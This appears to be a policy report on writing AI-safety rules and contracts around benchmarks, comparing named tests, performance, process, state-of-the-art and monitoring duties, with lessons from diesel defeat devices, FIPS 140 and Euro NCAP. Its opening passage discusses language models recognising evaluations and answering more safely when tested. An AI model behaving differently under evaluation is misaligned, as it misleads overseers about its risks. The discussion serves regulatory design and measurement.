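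Asking the product whether it thinks it is being tested is unreliable because the question is itself a clue, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. A better method is to send the same harmful requests both in the test's usual format and in ordinary-looking conversations. If the product gives more harmful answers in the conversations, the named test understates the risk.

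A fixed named test becomes easier for products to recognize every year, because its format stays the same and developers train new models on text that includes more and more papers, manuals and discussions about it. A fresh equivalent test in the same format gives the product the same clues, so the product may score too well on both tests, and comparing the scores would show no gap.

### Whether a mandate makes fitting worse

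None of these studies separates the effect of a law or contract from that of ordinary competition for scores. The AI reruns involved benchmarks that developers used for research and publicity, and no regulator required a pass. Car manufacturers strengthened the driver's side for a voluntary rating they could advertise. Fitting can therefore happen without a mandate, but these cases don't show how much more of it a mandate would cause.

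The school study comes closest, because a public authority imposed the test and published the results. Koretz and colleagues used some pupils from a district where little depended on scores to adjust their alternative test. But the study had no comparable schools that used Test B without pressure over scores, so it can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of using the same test for four years.

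A mandate probably increases fitting because it raises the stakes. But it could reduce fitting if it brought independent testing and penalties for cheating, which public rankings usually lack. Rule-writers should therefore expect some fitting in any popular benchmark and treat the additional effect of a mandate as unknown.

Governments could measure that effect when they introduce a rule. An agency would need to run the named test and a fresh equivalent before announcing the rule, because suppliers may start to prepare as soon as they hear of it, and again a year or two after the rule takes effect. It would test products that the rule covers and similar products that it does not. If the gap between scores on the two tests grew much more among the covered products, the rule would be the likely cause. The agency could also look at scores near the pass mark. If products clustered just inside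 2 percent on Harm-1000 but were spread evenly on the fresh test, suppliers had probably aimed at the threshold.

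## Choosing what the rule should demand

Suppliers are likely to fit their products to any test that matters enough, so a rule-writer may prefer a requirement that doesn't name a test. The rule can instead state a result, prescribe a process, require suppliers to use the best known methods, or require monitoring once people use the product. Someone still has to test the product under each of these rules, which differ mainly in who chooses the test and how easily that person can change it.

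### One aim, five drafts

Suppose the health ministry wants its assistant to give no usable help with chemical weapons. It could write that aim into a contract in at least five ways. Chem-500 is a fictional benchmark.

| Form | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Named test | "The assistant shall give harmful answers to at most 2 of the 500 requests in Chem-500." |
| Performance-based requirement | "People using the assistant shall get no closer to making a chemical weapon than similar people using only a search engine." |
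| Management-based requirement | "The supplier shall identify how the assistant could help someone make a chemical weapon, install safeguards, test them, correct failures and keep records." |
| State-of-the-art duty | "The supplier shall use the most effective safeguards and evaluation methods available at the time." |
| Monitoring in use | "The supplier shall review real conversations every month and report any usable help to the ministry within three days." |

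Each clause gives the supplier something different to aim for.

| Form | What the supplier optimizes | Who judges | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Its score on 500 requests | Anyone who can run the test | Building and replacing the test | The product passes but helps with requests that the test omits |
| Performance-based | The result of whatever study the ministry accepts | The ministry or a laboratory | Realistic studies | The study becomes the real rule |
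| Management-based | Its documents, unless inspectors look further | Inspectors | Staff time on both sides | Good paperwork hides weak safeguards |
| State of the art | Keeping level with leading rivals | Experts, then courts | Expert staff and lawsuits | Experts disagree, or officials rely on an old description |
| Monitoring in use | A low number of reported incidents | The ministry, from the supplier's data | Reviewing conversations and protecting privacy | Harm comes before detection, or nobody notices it |

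All five drafts share a weakness with Harm-1000, because an assistant could satisfy them by refusing every question, including useful ones about household chemicals. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls this tunnel vision and gives the example of child-resistant packaging. US regulators first required containers that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so some left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually added a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. Whichever form the ministry chooses, its rule also needs a clause requiring assistants to answer legitimate questions.

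### The case for stating the result

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarizes a workshop where academics and officials from a dozen US agencies discussed rules that require a result. In one example, a loose rule requires a railway to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Under either rule, the railway decides how to do it.

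That freedom saves money, because a company usually knows its own business better than an official does and can look for the cheapest method. The rule can also keep working when the technology changes. Under the ministry's performance-based clause, a supplier could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter its answers, and could switch when someone invented a better method. If the contract prescribed a particular filter, suppliers would have to keep using it even after a better method appeared.

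US presidents have told agencies since 1993 to prefer performance standards where feasible. Official guidance calls them "generally superior" to design standards, which prescribe the means (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019, *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*). The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still considered the reasons for preferring them largely theoretical.

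Small suppliers may prefer to be told what to do, since working out their own method costs money. Governments and trade associations often respond with voluntary guidance, which companies and inspectors may come to treat as binding. If the ministry's guidance mentioned Chem-500, the contract could come to depend on that test after all.

### A result still needs a test

Montgomery and colleagues use Hemenway's 1980 division of a performance standard into three parts. The requirement describes the desired quality in words, the criterion sets a level, and the test checks whether a product reaches it. A rule that names a benchmark and a pass mark fixes all three parts, while a performance-based requirement may fix only the first two and let officials choose the test later.

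For the chemical-weapons clause, the ministry could recruit people with some training in chemistry, give half of them the assistant and the rest a search engine, and ask experts to grade the plans they write. Suppose 10 percent of the search-engine group would write a workable plan. The ministry would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent with the assistant. At €1,000 a person, the study would cost €400,000 for one version of one product. It would also miss a rise from 10 to 15 percent about two times in three, so failing to detect a rise would not prove that the assistant gives no help.

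A ministry that has to repeat this for ten suppliers and several updates a year will look for something cheaper, such as a set of written questions with a pass mark. Suppliers would then focus on passing those questions, and the clause about what people can do with the assistant would have little practical effect.

Rare disasters make measurement even harder. Officials can measure smoke from a chimney continuously, but they can only predict how a nuclear plant would behave in an accident that has never happened. One participant in the 2002 workshop warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies present or interpret their own predictions so that their plans look safe. An AI supplier could do this in good faith, for example by testing only the requests its own chemists think of and missing those an attacker would make.

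### Diesel engines that passed the test

The best evidence that a test can replace the law it is meant to enforce comes from two diesel engine scandals. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) studies the earlier one in depth. US rules limited the nitrogen oxides that truck engines could emit, because these gases help form harmful ozone. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested their engines in a laboratory.

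*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, an essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, explains that the test averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, or turning force. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the test imitated stop-and-go city driving. Trucks on long journeys spend much of their time at a steady highway speed.

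By the mid-1990s almost every new truck had electronic engine controls. Manufacturers programmed them to keep emissions low under test conditions and to change the settings after the truck had been on the open road for some time. The new settings saved fuel and made the engine more responsive, which customers wanted, but produced more nitrogen oxides.

Seven manufacturers made 1.3 million diesel engines with emissions up to three times the permitted level, according to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash report that the engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. One estimate compared this to adding 65 million cars to the road. The extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

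The error also affected states' air-quality plans. EPA used laboratory results in the model that states relied on for planning, so the model underestimated truck emissions. Correcting it would have shown that some states needed to make further cuts elsewhere. Officials who have used a misleading AI test's scores in other plans may similarly resist replacing the test.

In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, or about $64 an engine. The full settlement cost them more than $1 billion, or at least $770 an engine, because they also had to develop cleaner engines and pay for environmental projects.

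The law banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving conditions. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported that the manufacturers denied polluting illegally and felt betrayed by the agency. Some critics of EPA argued that it had sued them for failing a test it had never written. An AI supplier could make the same argument if the benchmark were the only precise part of a rule. Banning products from behaving differently in tests helps to answer that argument, but the regulator still has to show that a product does this.

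Volkswagen's software went further and apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment. For nearly seven years, its diesel cars met the US limit in the laboratory while emitting up to about 40 times as much on the road. A small non-profit group exposed the difference by paying a university researcher to test two cars in normal driving. Volkswagen then had to pay $14.7 billion under a judgment.

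Both cases come from one industry, and people know about them because the rules failed, so they can't show how often performance standards fail. They are still strong evidence about laboratory tests. EPA had a numerical limit, expert staff and a ban on defeat devices, and it had seen the same trick ten years before Volkswagen used it. It missed the deception because it did too little road testing.

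A narrow test can also distort a product without any deception. Early US air bag tests used crash dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed air bags that passed, and these saved many people but killed some children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes.

### Measuring on the road

After the truck settlement, EPA added limits that apply across a wide range of engine speeds and loads. Inspectors can average emissions over as little as 30 seconds of driving, and manufacturers have no fixed driving cycle to program for. *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026) credits the rules that followed the scandal with significant cuts in nitrogen oxides and soot from trucks. Cooke works for an advocacy group that supports the rules, and some of the cuts came from tighter limits rather than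 better testing.

The improvement also made compliance harder. In a passage that Montgomery and colleagues quote, Coglianese describes how EPA kept adding testing requirements until manufacturers employed teams of engineers just to understand and follow them. A rule that gave companies freedom over their engines came to prescribe the tests in great detail. Regulators who try to close every gap in an AI benchmark by adding more instructions may create the same problem.

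Europe added a road test for new car models in 2017. A technician attaches portable equipment to the exhaust and drives in ordinary traffic, in town, on country roads and on a motorway. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times as much in the road test, or 168 milligrams, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. They reduced the allowance for new models to 1.43 times the limit in 2020 and 1.1 times in 2023.

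Before the road test became mandatory, diesel cars that met the 80-milligram limit in the laboratory often emitted several times as much on the road, averaging about seven times the limit in one set of measurements from 2014. Roadside sensors that measure passing cars' exhaust have since found much lower emissions from models that had to pass the road test. Lawsuits and bad publicity after the Volkswagen scandal also pushed manufacturers to improve, so the road test doesn't account for all of the improvement. The test also covers only certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures and altitudes, and manufacturers can still optimize for those conditions.

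For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent is to examine real conversations. This works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no usable help with chemical weapons. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the public has 10 million conversations a month with the assistant, up to 10,000 of them could contain such help.

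Reviewers would do better to concentrate on conversations that mention relevant chemicals, although they would miss users who disguise their purpose. They could also seldom tell from a conversation whether the user already knew the answer or used it, whereas a car inspector can measure pollution directly at the exhaust. Monitoring is useful as a check on other safeguards, but the danger is too serious for the ministry to wait for harmful results before it acts.

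### Requiring a process

When a regulator can't measure the result well, it can use a management-based requirement instead. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how US food regulators adopted this approach. Inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control those hazards, and set a limit for each point. If a plant exceeds a limit, it has to find and remove the cause. Inspectors don't approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, check the records and take their own samples.

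The ministry's management-based clause could work much the same way. A supplier would list the routes to misuse, such as long conversations, uploaded documents and tools that search scientific papers, then set a limit and a response for each. The supplier would also have to look for new routes, so the clause could cover dangers that nobody had put in a benchmark.

Coglianese and Lazer use a model to show when a company will do this properly. Planning costs the company *C*, and carrying out the plan is worth *M*, which is negative if the safeguards cost more than they bring in. The company expects a penalty of *P*₁ if it doesn't plan and *P*₂ if it plans but doesn't act. Once it has a plan, it will act only if *M* is greater than −*P*₂. Suppose a filter for chemical-weapons requests would cost a supplier €500,000 more than it earned. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of noticing that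 the filter is missing, installing it is cheaper only if the fine exceeds €5 million.

Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for problems. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 on average before its cost. But there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a problem the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on. With both possibilities counted, planning loses $100,000 on average, so the company prefers not to know. An AI rule that punished suppliers only for dangers they had already found would have the same effect, so the rule should also penalize failing to look.

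Sometimes it is enough to require a plan. Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but did not require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Those companies could save money by using fewer chemicals. A supplier gains less from preventing a rare chemical attack, so the ministry should require it to carry out its plan as well as write one.

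The approach demands a lot from inspectors. A 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office found that food inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate plants' plans. A regulator that doesn't understand AI evaluations could similarly approve a long file without noticing that the supplier had tested only easy requests. Detailed instructions for the plan make inspection easier but remove some of the freedom that made the approach attractive.

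The Department of Agriculture combined its process rules with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A plant could not rely on good records alone if samples showed too much contamination. The limits would not have been enough without the process rules, because laboratories could test only so many samples and plants sometimes had to ship meat before the results came back. An AI regulator could similarly use hidden tests to check whether a supplier's process is working.

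### The state of the art as a legal duty

The EU code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, a type of duty with a long history in German law. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took the precautions necessary under "the state of science and technology". The court had to decide whether the legislature could use such an open phrase or had to settle the details itself. It upheld the phrase, partly because a fixed rule could fall behind new knowledge and protect people less well.

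The court distinguished three phrases that German laws use.

| Phrase | What officials have to find out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognized rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Easiest to establish, but behind the latest methods |
| State of the art | What the most advanced feasible methods can achieve, even if most practitioners haven't adopted them | More demanding, and harder to prove in a dispute |
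| State of science and technology | What precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | No permit if the necessary precautions aren't yet possible |

An AI rule-writer should decide which of these levels "state of the art" means. If researchers discovered that assistants can help with a step in making a weapon, and nobody knew how to prevent it reliably, a supplier using the best available safeguard would comply at the middle level but could not release the product at the strictest. If the phrase meant only what most suppliers accept, a company could keep using a popular benchmark long after researchers had shown that it no longer worked.

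EU law on large industrial plants shows how slowly an official definition of the state of the art can change. Permits for these plants have to reflect the "best available techniques", which must be effective and economically viable for the industry. Working groups with members from industry, governments, environmental organizations and the European Commission prepare reference documents that describe these techniques. The Commission aims to revise each document within eight years.

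The European Commission published its reference document on the best available techniques for large combustion plants, such as coal-fired power stations, in 2006 and replaced it in 2017. Existing plants then had up to four years to comply, so a power station could operate until 2021 under a permit that reflected a 15-year-old description of the best techniques. At that pace, an official list of AI safeguards from 2026 could still apply in 2041.

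An official description has benefits, despite the delay. Companies know what they have to do, local officials don't have to research every technique, and a court can check a permit against a published text. A regulator could keep those benefits by publishing a short list of acceptable evaluation methods as a starting point and requiring suppliers to use a better method when one becomes available.

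Whoever describes the state of the art also has power over competitors. Plant operators have much of the data on how well their equipment works, so regulators depend on them. The largest AI developers are in a similar position, because they have the most capable models and develop many of the methods for testing them. If "state of the art" meant whatever those companies do, they could weaken the duty if they all did less. A regulator should also consider methods from universities, public institutes and smaller companies. It should check whether small suppliers can afford those methods, because a duty that only three companies can meet may reduce competition more than it improves safety.

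### Evaluations that buyers build themselves

A buyer can also design its own evaluation around its intended use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for this. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the initial draft, AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 6 October, particularly inviting them from buyers and others who use evaluation reports.

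The draft sets out a four-stage method that starts from an organization's own objectives. The resulting assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, tests the system with "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights described it similarly in the headline *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*.

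As a made-up example, the health ministry might want to measure how much usable help an assistant gives with chemical weapons and how well it answers legitimate questions. The Events could include a session in which chemists try to get that help from the assistant and a trial in which pharmacists use it in their normal work. A Tool could search the assistant's answers for dangerous details. If suppliers learned to predict the chemists' requests, the ministry could redesign that session and keep the rest of the assessment.

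This would make it harder for suppliers to fit a product to one test that every buyer uses. It would also give up most of the advantages of a shared test, including comparable results and lower costs for small suppliers and buyers. The ministry would still have to decide which results are good enough to justify a purchase, and a losing bidder could challenge that decision.

The draft is therefore more useful for adding checks that suit a particular purchase than for replacing shared benchmarks. NIST still covers benchmarks in a separate draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, and it asked commenters when these are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

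### Matching the form to the problem

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on two conditions. If officials can measure the result cheaply, a performance standard should work. If companies resemble each other and their technology changes slowly, officials can prescribe a particular technology. When neither condition holds, the case for regulating how companies manage risk is strong. AI suppliers use different safeguards and change them often, so prescribing one safeguard will seldom work for long. The choice between regulating results and regulating management then depends mostly on how well officials can measure the harm.

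The regulator's ability and the number of suppliers matter too. The table gives the conditions that favour each form.

| Form | Harm | Regulator | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | A standard test measures it well, and suppliers can't easily game the test | Has few experts but can replace the test quickly | Many, with similar products |
| Performance-based | Officials can measure it cheaply under realistic conditions | Can run or commission its own tests | Many, with different methods |
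| Management-based | Rare or hard to measure before release | Can judge a plan and inspect the work behind it | Few enough to inspect one by one |
| State of the art | Understood well enough to compare methods, which are improving quickly | Has technical experts and can defend their judgement in court | Several, so that officials can compare their practice |
| Monitoring in use | Frequent and visible, with limited damage from each failure | Has access to reliable data on use | Any number, if reporting is largely automatic |

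The number of suppliers matters because a shared test costs a lot to build but little to run again. Suppose a careful review of one supplier's safety process costs the ministry €300,000, while a good test costs €2 million to build and €20,000 to run on each product. Reviews are slightly cheaper for seven suppliers, at €2.1 million against €2.14 million, but the test is cheaper for eight, at €2.16 million against €2.4 million. If the test is useful for only one year and the reviews last two, the ministry has to build and run two tests for every round of reviews, and it needs at least 16 suppliers before testing costs less.

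Cost alone shouldn't decide what the rule demands when one failure could kill many people. For chemical weapons, the ministry would do best to make a management-based requirement the main duty, because the harm is rare and hard to measure. It could add a hidden test to catch suppliers who document safeguards but barely apply them, and monitor real conversations for misuse that the supplier didn't anticipate and the test didn't cover. If it lacks the experts to inspect a supplier's process, it should hire a laboratory or share staff with another agency before relying on that requirement.

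A town council that buys a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection has a much easier choice. Wrong answers are common enough to count and easy to correct, and a clerk can recognize them. The council can require 98 percent of answers to be right, check a fresh sample of real conversations every month and withhold part of the payment when the chatbot falls short.

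## Wording the requirement and planning the test's retirement

A rule will probably rely on a test whatever form it takes, and the rule's wording affects how hard that test is to replace. It is usually safest to put the required result in the rule and the accepted tests on a list that officials can change. Each test on the list should have an expiry date, and suppliers should be free to propose another test if they can show it is as demanding.

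### Citing one edition or the latest

A static reference cites one dated edition of a test or standard, while a dynamic reference cites whichever edition is current. US federal agencies must use static references when they make an outside document part of a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits incorporation to the approved edition and excludes future revisions. The agency's regulation must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, according to the eCFR, the code's online version. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice of the change, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

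A static reference tells suppliers exactly what to follow, but it goes out of date. Early editions of the code cited many documents that their publishers had since revised. Agencies sometimes enforced the newer version, so a company that relied on the printed regulation would have followed the wrong version. Virginia's face recognition law had a milder form of this problem when it kept a name that NIST had dropped.

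FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules (the software or hardware that encrypts data), is a current example. The Federal Register notice (2019) applies the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759, both international standards. ISO (2025) has withdrawn the 2012 edition and published its replacement on 26 February 2025. According to *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* by atsec, a testing laboratory, the new editions of both standards draw on five years of feedback from NIST's staff, laboratories and suppliers. But NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, last updated in November 2025, still cites the 2012 and 2017 editions.

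NIST can change some of the detail more quickly. It may replace several annexes of ISO/IEC 19790, including the list of approved encryption methods, with its own documents. NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* explains that the agency later moved such lists to web pages so that it could update them faster. An AI rule could likewise state the required result in its main text and list the accepted tests in an annex.

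### The objection to dynamic references

A dynamic reference avoids the delay but lets the test's owner change the rule. If a contract required a pass on "Harm-1000 as amended", the owner could remove the 200 hardest requests, and products that had failed the day before might pass.

Courts may also refuse to enforce a rule that refers to the latest version of a private document. In 1996 Pennsylvania told doctors to rate injured workers' impairment with "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A worker with a rating below 50 percent could lose the right to unlimited benefits. The state's Supreme Court struck down the provision in 2017 because the legislature had handed its power to a private association. In 2018 legislators named the guide's April 2009 printing instead, and the association has since published newer versions. Federal courts in the US have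 generally let private bodies help write rules as long as a government agency has the final say.

A rule-writer can keep that final say with the government without fixing one edition forever.

| Wording | When a new edition takes effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Harm-1000, version 2.1 of 4 March 2026" | After someone amends the rule | The rule keeps an outdated test |
| "Harm-1000 as amended" | When the owner publishes it | The owner controls the rule |
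| "The edition of Harm-1000 on the agency's list" | When the agency lists it | The agency is slow to act |
| "Harm-1000 as amended, unless the agency objects within 90 days" | After 90 days | The agency fails to notice a bad change |

The third wording suits most rules with a pass mark, because an official has to look at each new edition before it is used to decide any sale. The fourth needs less work, but its safety depends on how attentive the agency is.

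### How the EU cites and withdraws standards

EU product law works much like the third wording. Companies that follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal get a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Each citation is to a particular edition, but the Commission can change it without amending the Act. When a standards body revises a standard, the Commission can cite the new edition and set a date on which the old one stops giving the presumption. Companies can use either edition until then.

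A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard that falls short of the law. The Commission may then withdraw its reference to the standard or restrict that reference to part of it. If a standard on AI accuracy named a benchmark whose items later leaked, the Commission could exclude the benchmark and keep the rest. Companies may also ignore a harmonised standard and show in another way that they comply with the law. They usually can't do this when a US regulation incorporates a document.

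The EU system has not solved the problem of private authorship. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit groups access to four of them. Readers of FIPS 140-3 have a similar problem because they normally have to buy the ISO documents. An agency that plans to list an AI test should first make sure that anyone can read the test's specification for free, even if the test items stay secret.

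### What "or equivalent" means

Trade and procurement law also discourages rules that accept only one product or test. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, buyers must, where appropriate, specify performance and function instead of design. If a buyer can't describe what it needs without naming a trademark or producer, it has to add words such as "or equivalent". Governments should also favor performance requirements under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers regulations. They should consider accepting other countries' regulations as equivalent, and should accept foreign test results whenever possible if those results give the same assurance. They may not keep a technical regulation once the circumstances that led to it are gone, so another government could cite this rule against a test that is no longer useful.

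Article 42 of EU Directive 2014/24 on public procurement lets buyers state a performance requirement or cite a standard, but they have to add "or equivalent" to each standard they cite. In January 2025 the EU Court of Justice applied the article to a buyer that wanted sewer pipes made of stoneware or concrete, and held that buyers normally can't require particular materials without adding those words. A private benchmark has less official standing than a European standard, so a careful buyer would also add "or equivalent" when naming a benchmark.

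Under Article 42, the buyer cannot reject a bid for failing to follow the cited standard if the bidder proves equivalence by any appropriate means. Article 44 lets the buyer ask for a report from a particular testing laboratory, but the buyer must also accept one from an equivalent laboratory. If a bidder could not get a report in time through no fault of its own, the buyer has to consider other proof, such as the manufacturer's technical file. A small AI company waiting for access to a hidden test could rely on this.

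US federal procurement law also favors requirements that state functions or performance. When an agency asks for a "brand name or equal" product, it must list the characteristics an equal product needs, and the bidder supplies the evidence. The government began rewriting its main acquisition regulation in 2025, so a drafter should check the clauses in force on the day of the tender. Federal law also requires an agency to re-examine within seven years any test that suppliers must pass before they can win a contract, but an AI benchmark can become saturated in one or two.

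### Proving that another AI test is as demanding

The words "or equivalent" help little if the rule names a test but not its purpose. A bidder offering a different test doesn't know whether it must match the original's topics, difficulty or style. The rule should therefore list the characteristics that matter, as US agencies do for products.

Copying the pass mark from one test to another can let unsafe products through. Suppose a supplier submits a result from Guard-1000, another fictional test, in which its chatbot gave 16 harmful answers to 1,000 requests. The chatbot would pass under Harm-1000's limit of 20. A laboratory runs both tests on the same ten reference chatbots, which give an average of 30 harmful answers on Harm-1000 and 18 on Guard-1000. Guard-1000 is easier, so the equivalent pass mark is about 12, and the supplier's chatbot fails.

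The correct mark could be anywhere from about 10 to 14 because of chance, even if every failure were independent. The calculation also assumes that the ratio between the tests is the same near the pass mark as elsewhere, so the laboratory should choose reference chatbots that score close to that mark. Experts still have to check that the tests cover the same harms, because equally difficult tests can measure different things.

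Suppliers could also run several tests and report only one they happened to pass. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 2.5 percent of requests should fail, but if it took five tests like Harm-1000 with independent results, it would have a 63 percent chance of passing at least one. A rule can prevent this by requiring the supplier to name its test before running it and to disclose every result.

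The amount of proof required can depend on how much has changed. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars in Europe, does this when a manufacturer wants one version of a car to share another's rating. Under its *Application of Star Rating* (2025), a version whose weight is within 10 percent of the tested car's needs no extra data on that point. If the difference is between 10 and 20 percent, the manufacturer supplies its own crash data, and above 20 percent Euro NCAP requires official tests. The scores must be within 10 percent of the originals and the overall rating at least as good. An AI buyer could likewise accept a supplier's own results for a small change to a filter but require an independent test for a new model.

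The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves room for other methods. In the code's safety chapter, the European Commission recognizes that a provider may find a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety, but the provider must demonstrate this.

### Criteria in place of a name

A rule can go further and specify only the conditions a test must meet, without naming a test. The table lists six suggested conditions for a chatbot safety test.

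| Criterion | What the rule could require | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Scores reflect the harm the rule is meant to prevent | Expert review of the items, and a check that scores don't simply follow general capability |
| Independence | No supplier chooses the items, runs the test or controls its revision | Ownership, funding and the names of those who can change it |
| Hidden items | Suppliers have not seen the items that count | Records of who had access, and how often each supplier submitted a product |
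| Coverage | The test includes every hazard that the rule lists | The number of items for each hazard, language and type of conversation |
| Maintenance | Someone corrects errors and replaces items | A record of changes, and enough money for the period of the listing |
| Saturation | The test still separates acceptable products from unacceptable ones | Recent results for approved products and for some that should fail |

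A pass mark based on an average can hide poor results on one hazard. If a test spreads 1,000 items evenly over 12 hazards, each hazard has about 83. A chatbot could give harmful answers to 20 of the 83 requests about one hazard, almost a quarter, and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The rule should therefore set a limit for each hazard as well as for the whole test. Even with those limits, 83 items are too few to show that a product is reliable. A chatbot that gave no harmful answers to them could still give harmful answers to up to about 3.5 percent of such requests in general.

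The right measure of saturation depends on what the test is used to decide. Akhtar and colleagues' index shows whether a test can separate the five best products, which matters for a ranking. A buyer with a pass mark needs to know whether the test still catches bad products, and can check by running it on a chatbot whose safeguards an engineer has partly switched off. If that chatbot passes, the test no longer works for this purpose, even if it ranks the other products well.

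Few public benchmarks would meet all six criteria today, so a rule requiring all of them might leave suppliers with no test to take. For a test that decides a sale, independence, hidden items and coverage should be mandatory, because a weakness in any of them lets a supplier pass with an unsafe system. An agency could accept a test with incomplete evidence of validity for a year while it collects more. An official, not the supplier, also has to decide which tests qualify.

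### How FIPS 140-2 ended

Even a well-chosen test needs an end date, or nobody may ever have to decide whether it still works. The US government has just finished retiring FIPS 140-2, a standard for encryption modules that preceded FIPS 140-3. These standards matter to suppliers because federal agencies treat data as unprotected unless a validated module encrypts it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
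| September 2020 | NIST begins to accept products for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2021 | NIST stops accepting most new products under FIPS 140-2 |
| April 2022 | NIST closes the remaining exceptions |
| June 2024 | NIST introduces two-year interim validations to reduce a backlog |
| September 2026 | The last FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical |

The old standard's retirement took seven and a half years from the approval of the new one. NIST planned to end new submissions under the old standard in September 2021 (*Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, 2020). It later gave suppliers that had already signed a contract with a laboratory until the end of March 2022 (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*). *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the certificates still became historical on 21 September 2026, the date in the 2020 plan.

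Certificates normally last five years, but NIST made every FIPS 140-2 certificate end by September 2026. A supplier that submitted a product on the last possible day in 2022 could use its certificate for less than four and a half years. This reduced the benefit of rushing a product through the old test just before it closed.

NIST also distinguished old certificates from revoked ones. According to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies may use a module on the active list in new and existing systems, and one on the historical list only in existing systems. They must stop using a module if NIST revokes its validation. Agencies therefore did not have to replace working equipment as soon as a standard changed.

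The validation process has been too slow for new technology. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* puts the usual time at 18 to 30 months, though Keyfactor sells software for managing the transition and benefits from urgency. Hurst (2026) describes one case in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added methods designed to resist quantum computers. NIST issued the certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Of 854 records under FIPS 140-3, Hurst found only 23 that covered either of the two main new methods. A buyer that had to use validated products therefore had few ways to adopt protection that web browsers already offered.

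A five-year certificate can also keep an outdated static reference in use. NIST's continually updated website, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), lists a module for the Go programming language whose certificate runs until 12 November 2031. The module could still count as approved in 2031 under requirements from 2012.

For AI products, a test's expiry date has to allow for the time that testing takes. If a test stays on the list for 24 months and a supplier needs 19 to get through it, only five months remain for new sales. One possible remedy is to review products more quickly and approve them for a shorter period, as with the two-year interim validations, which NIST reports greatly sped up its work.

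### Euro NCAP's timetable

Car manufacturers know years in advance when Euro NCAP will change its tests. Euro NCAP updated its requirements every year until 2016, then every two years. Euro NCAP (2020) found that the longer interval brought more stability, although each update may have become more substantial. It now allows three years between updates (Euro NCAP, 2025). *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives the start dates as 2026, 2029 and 2032.

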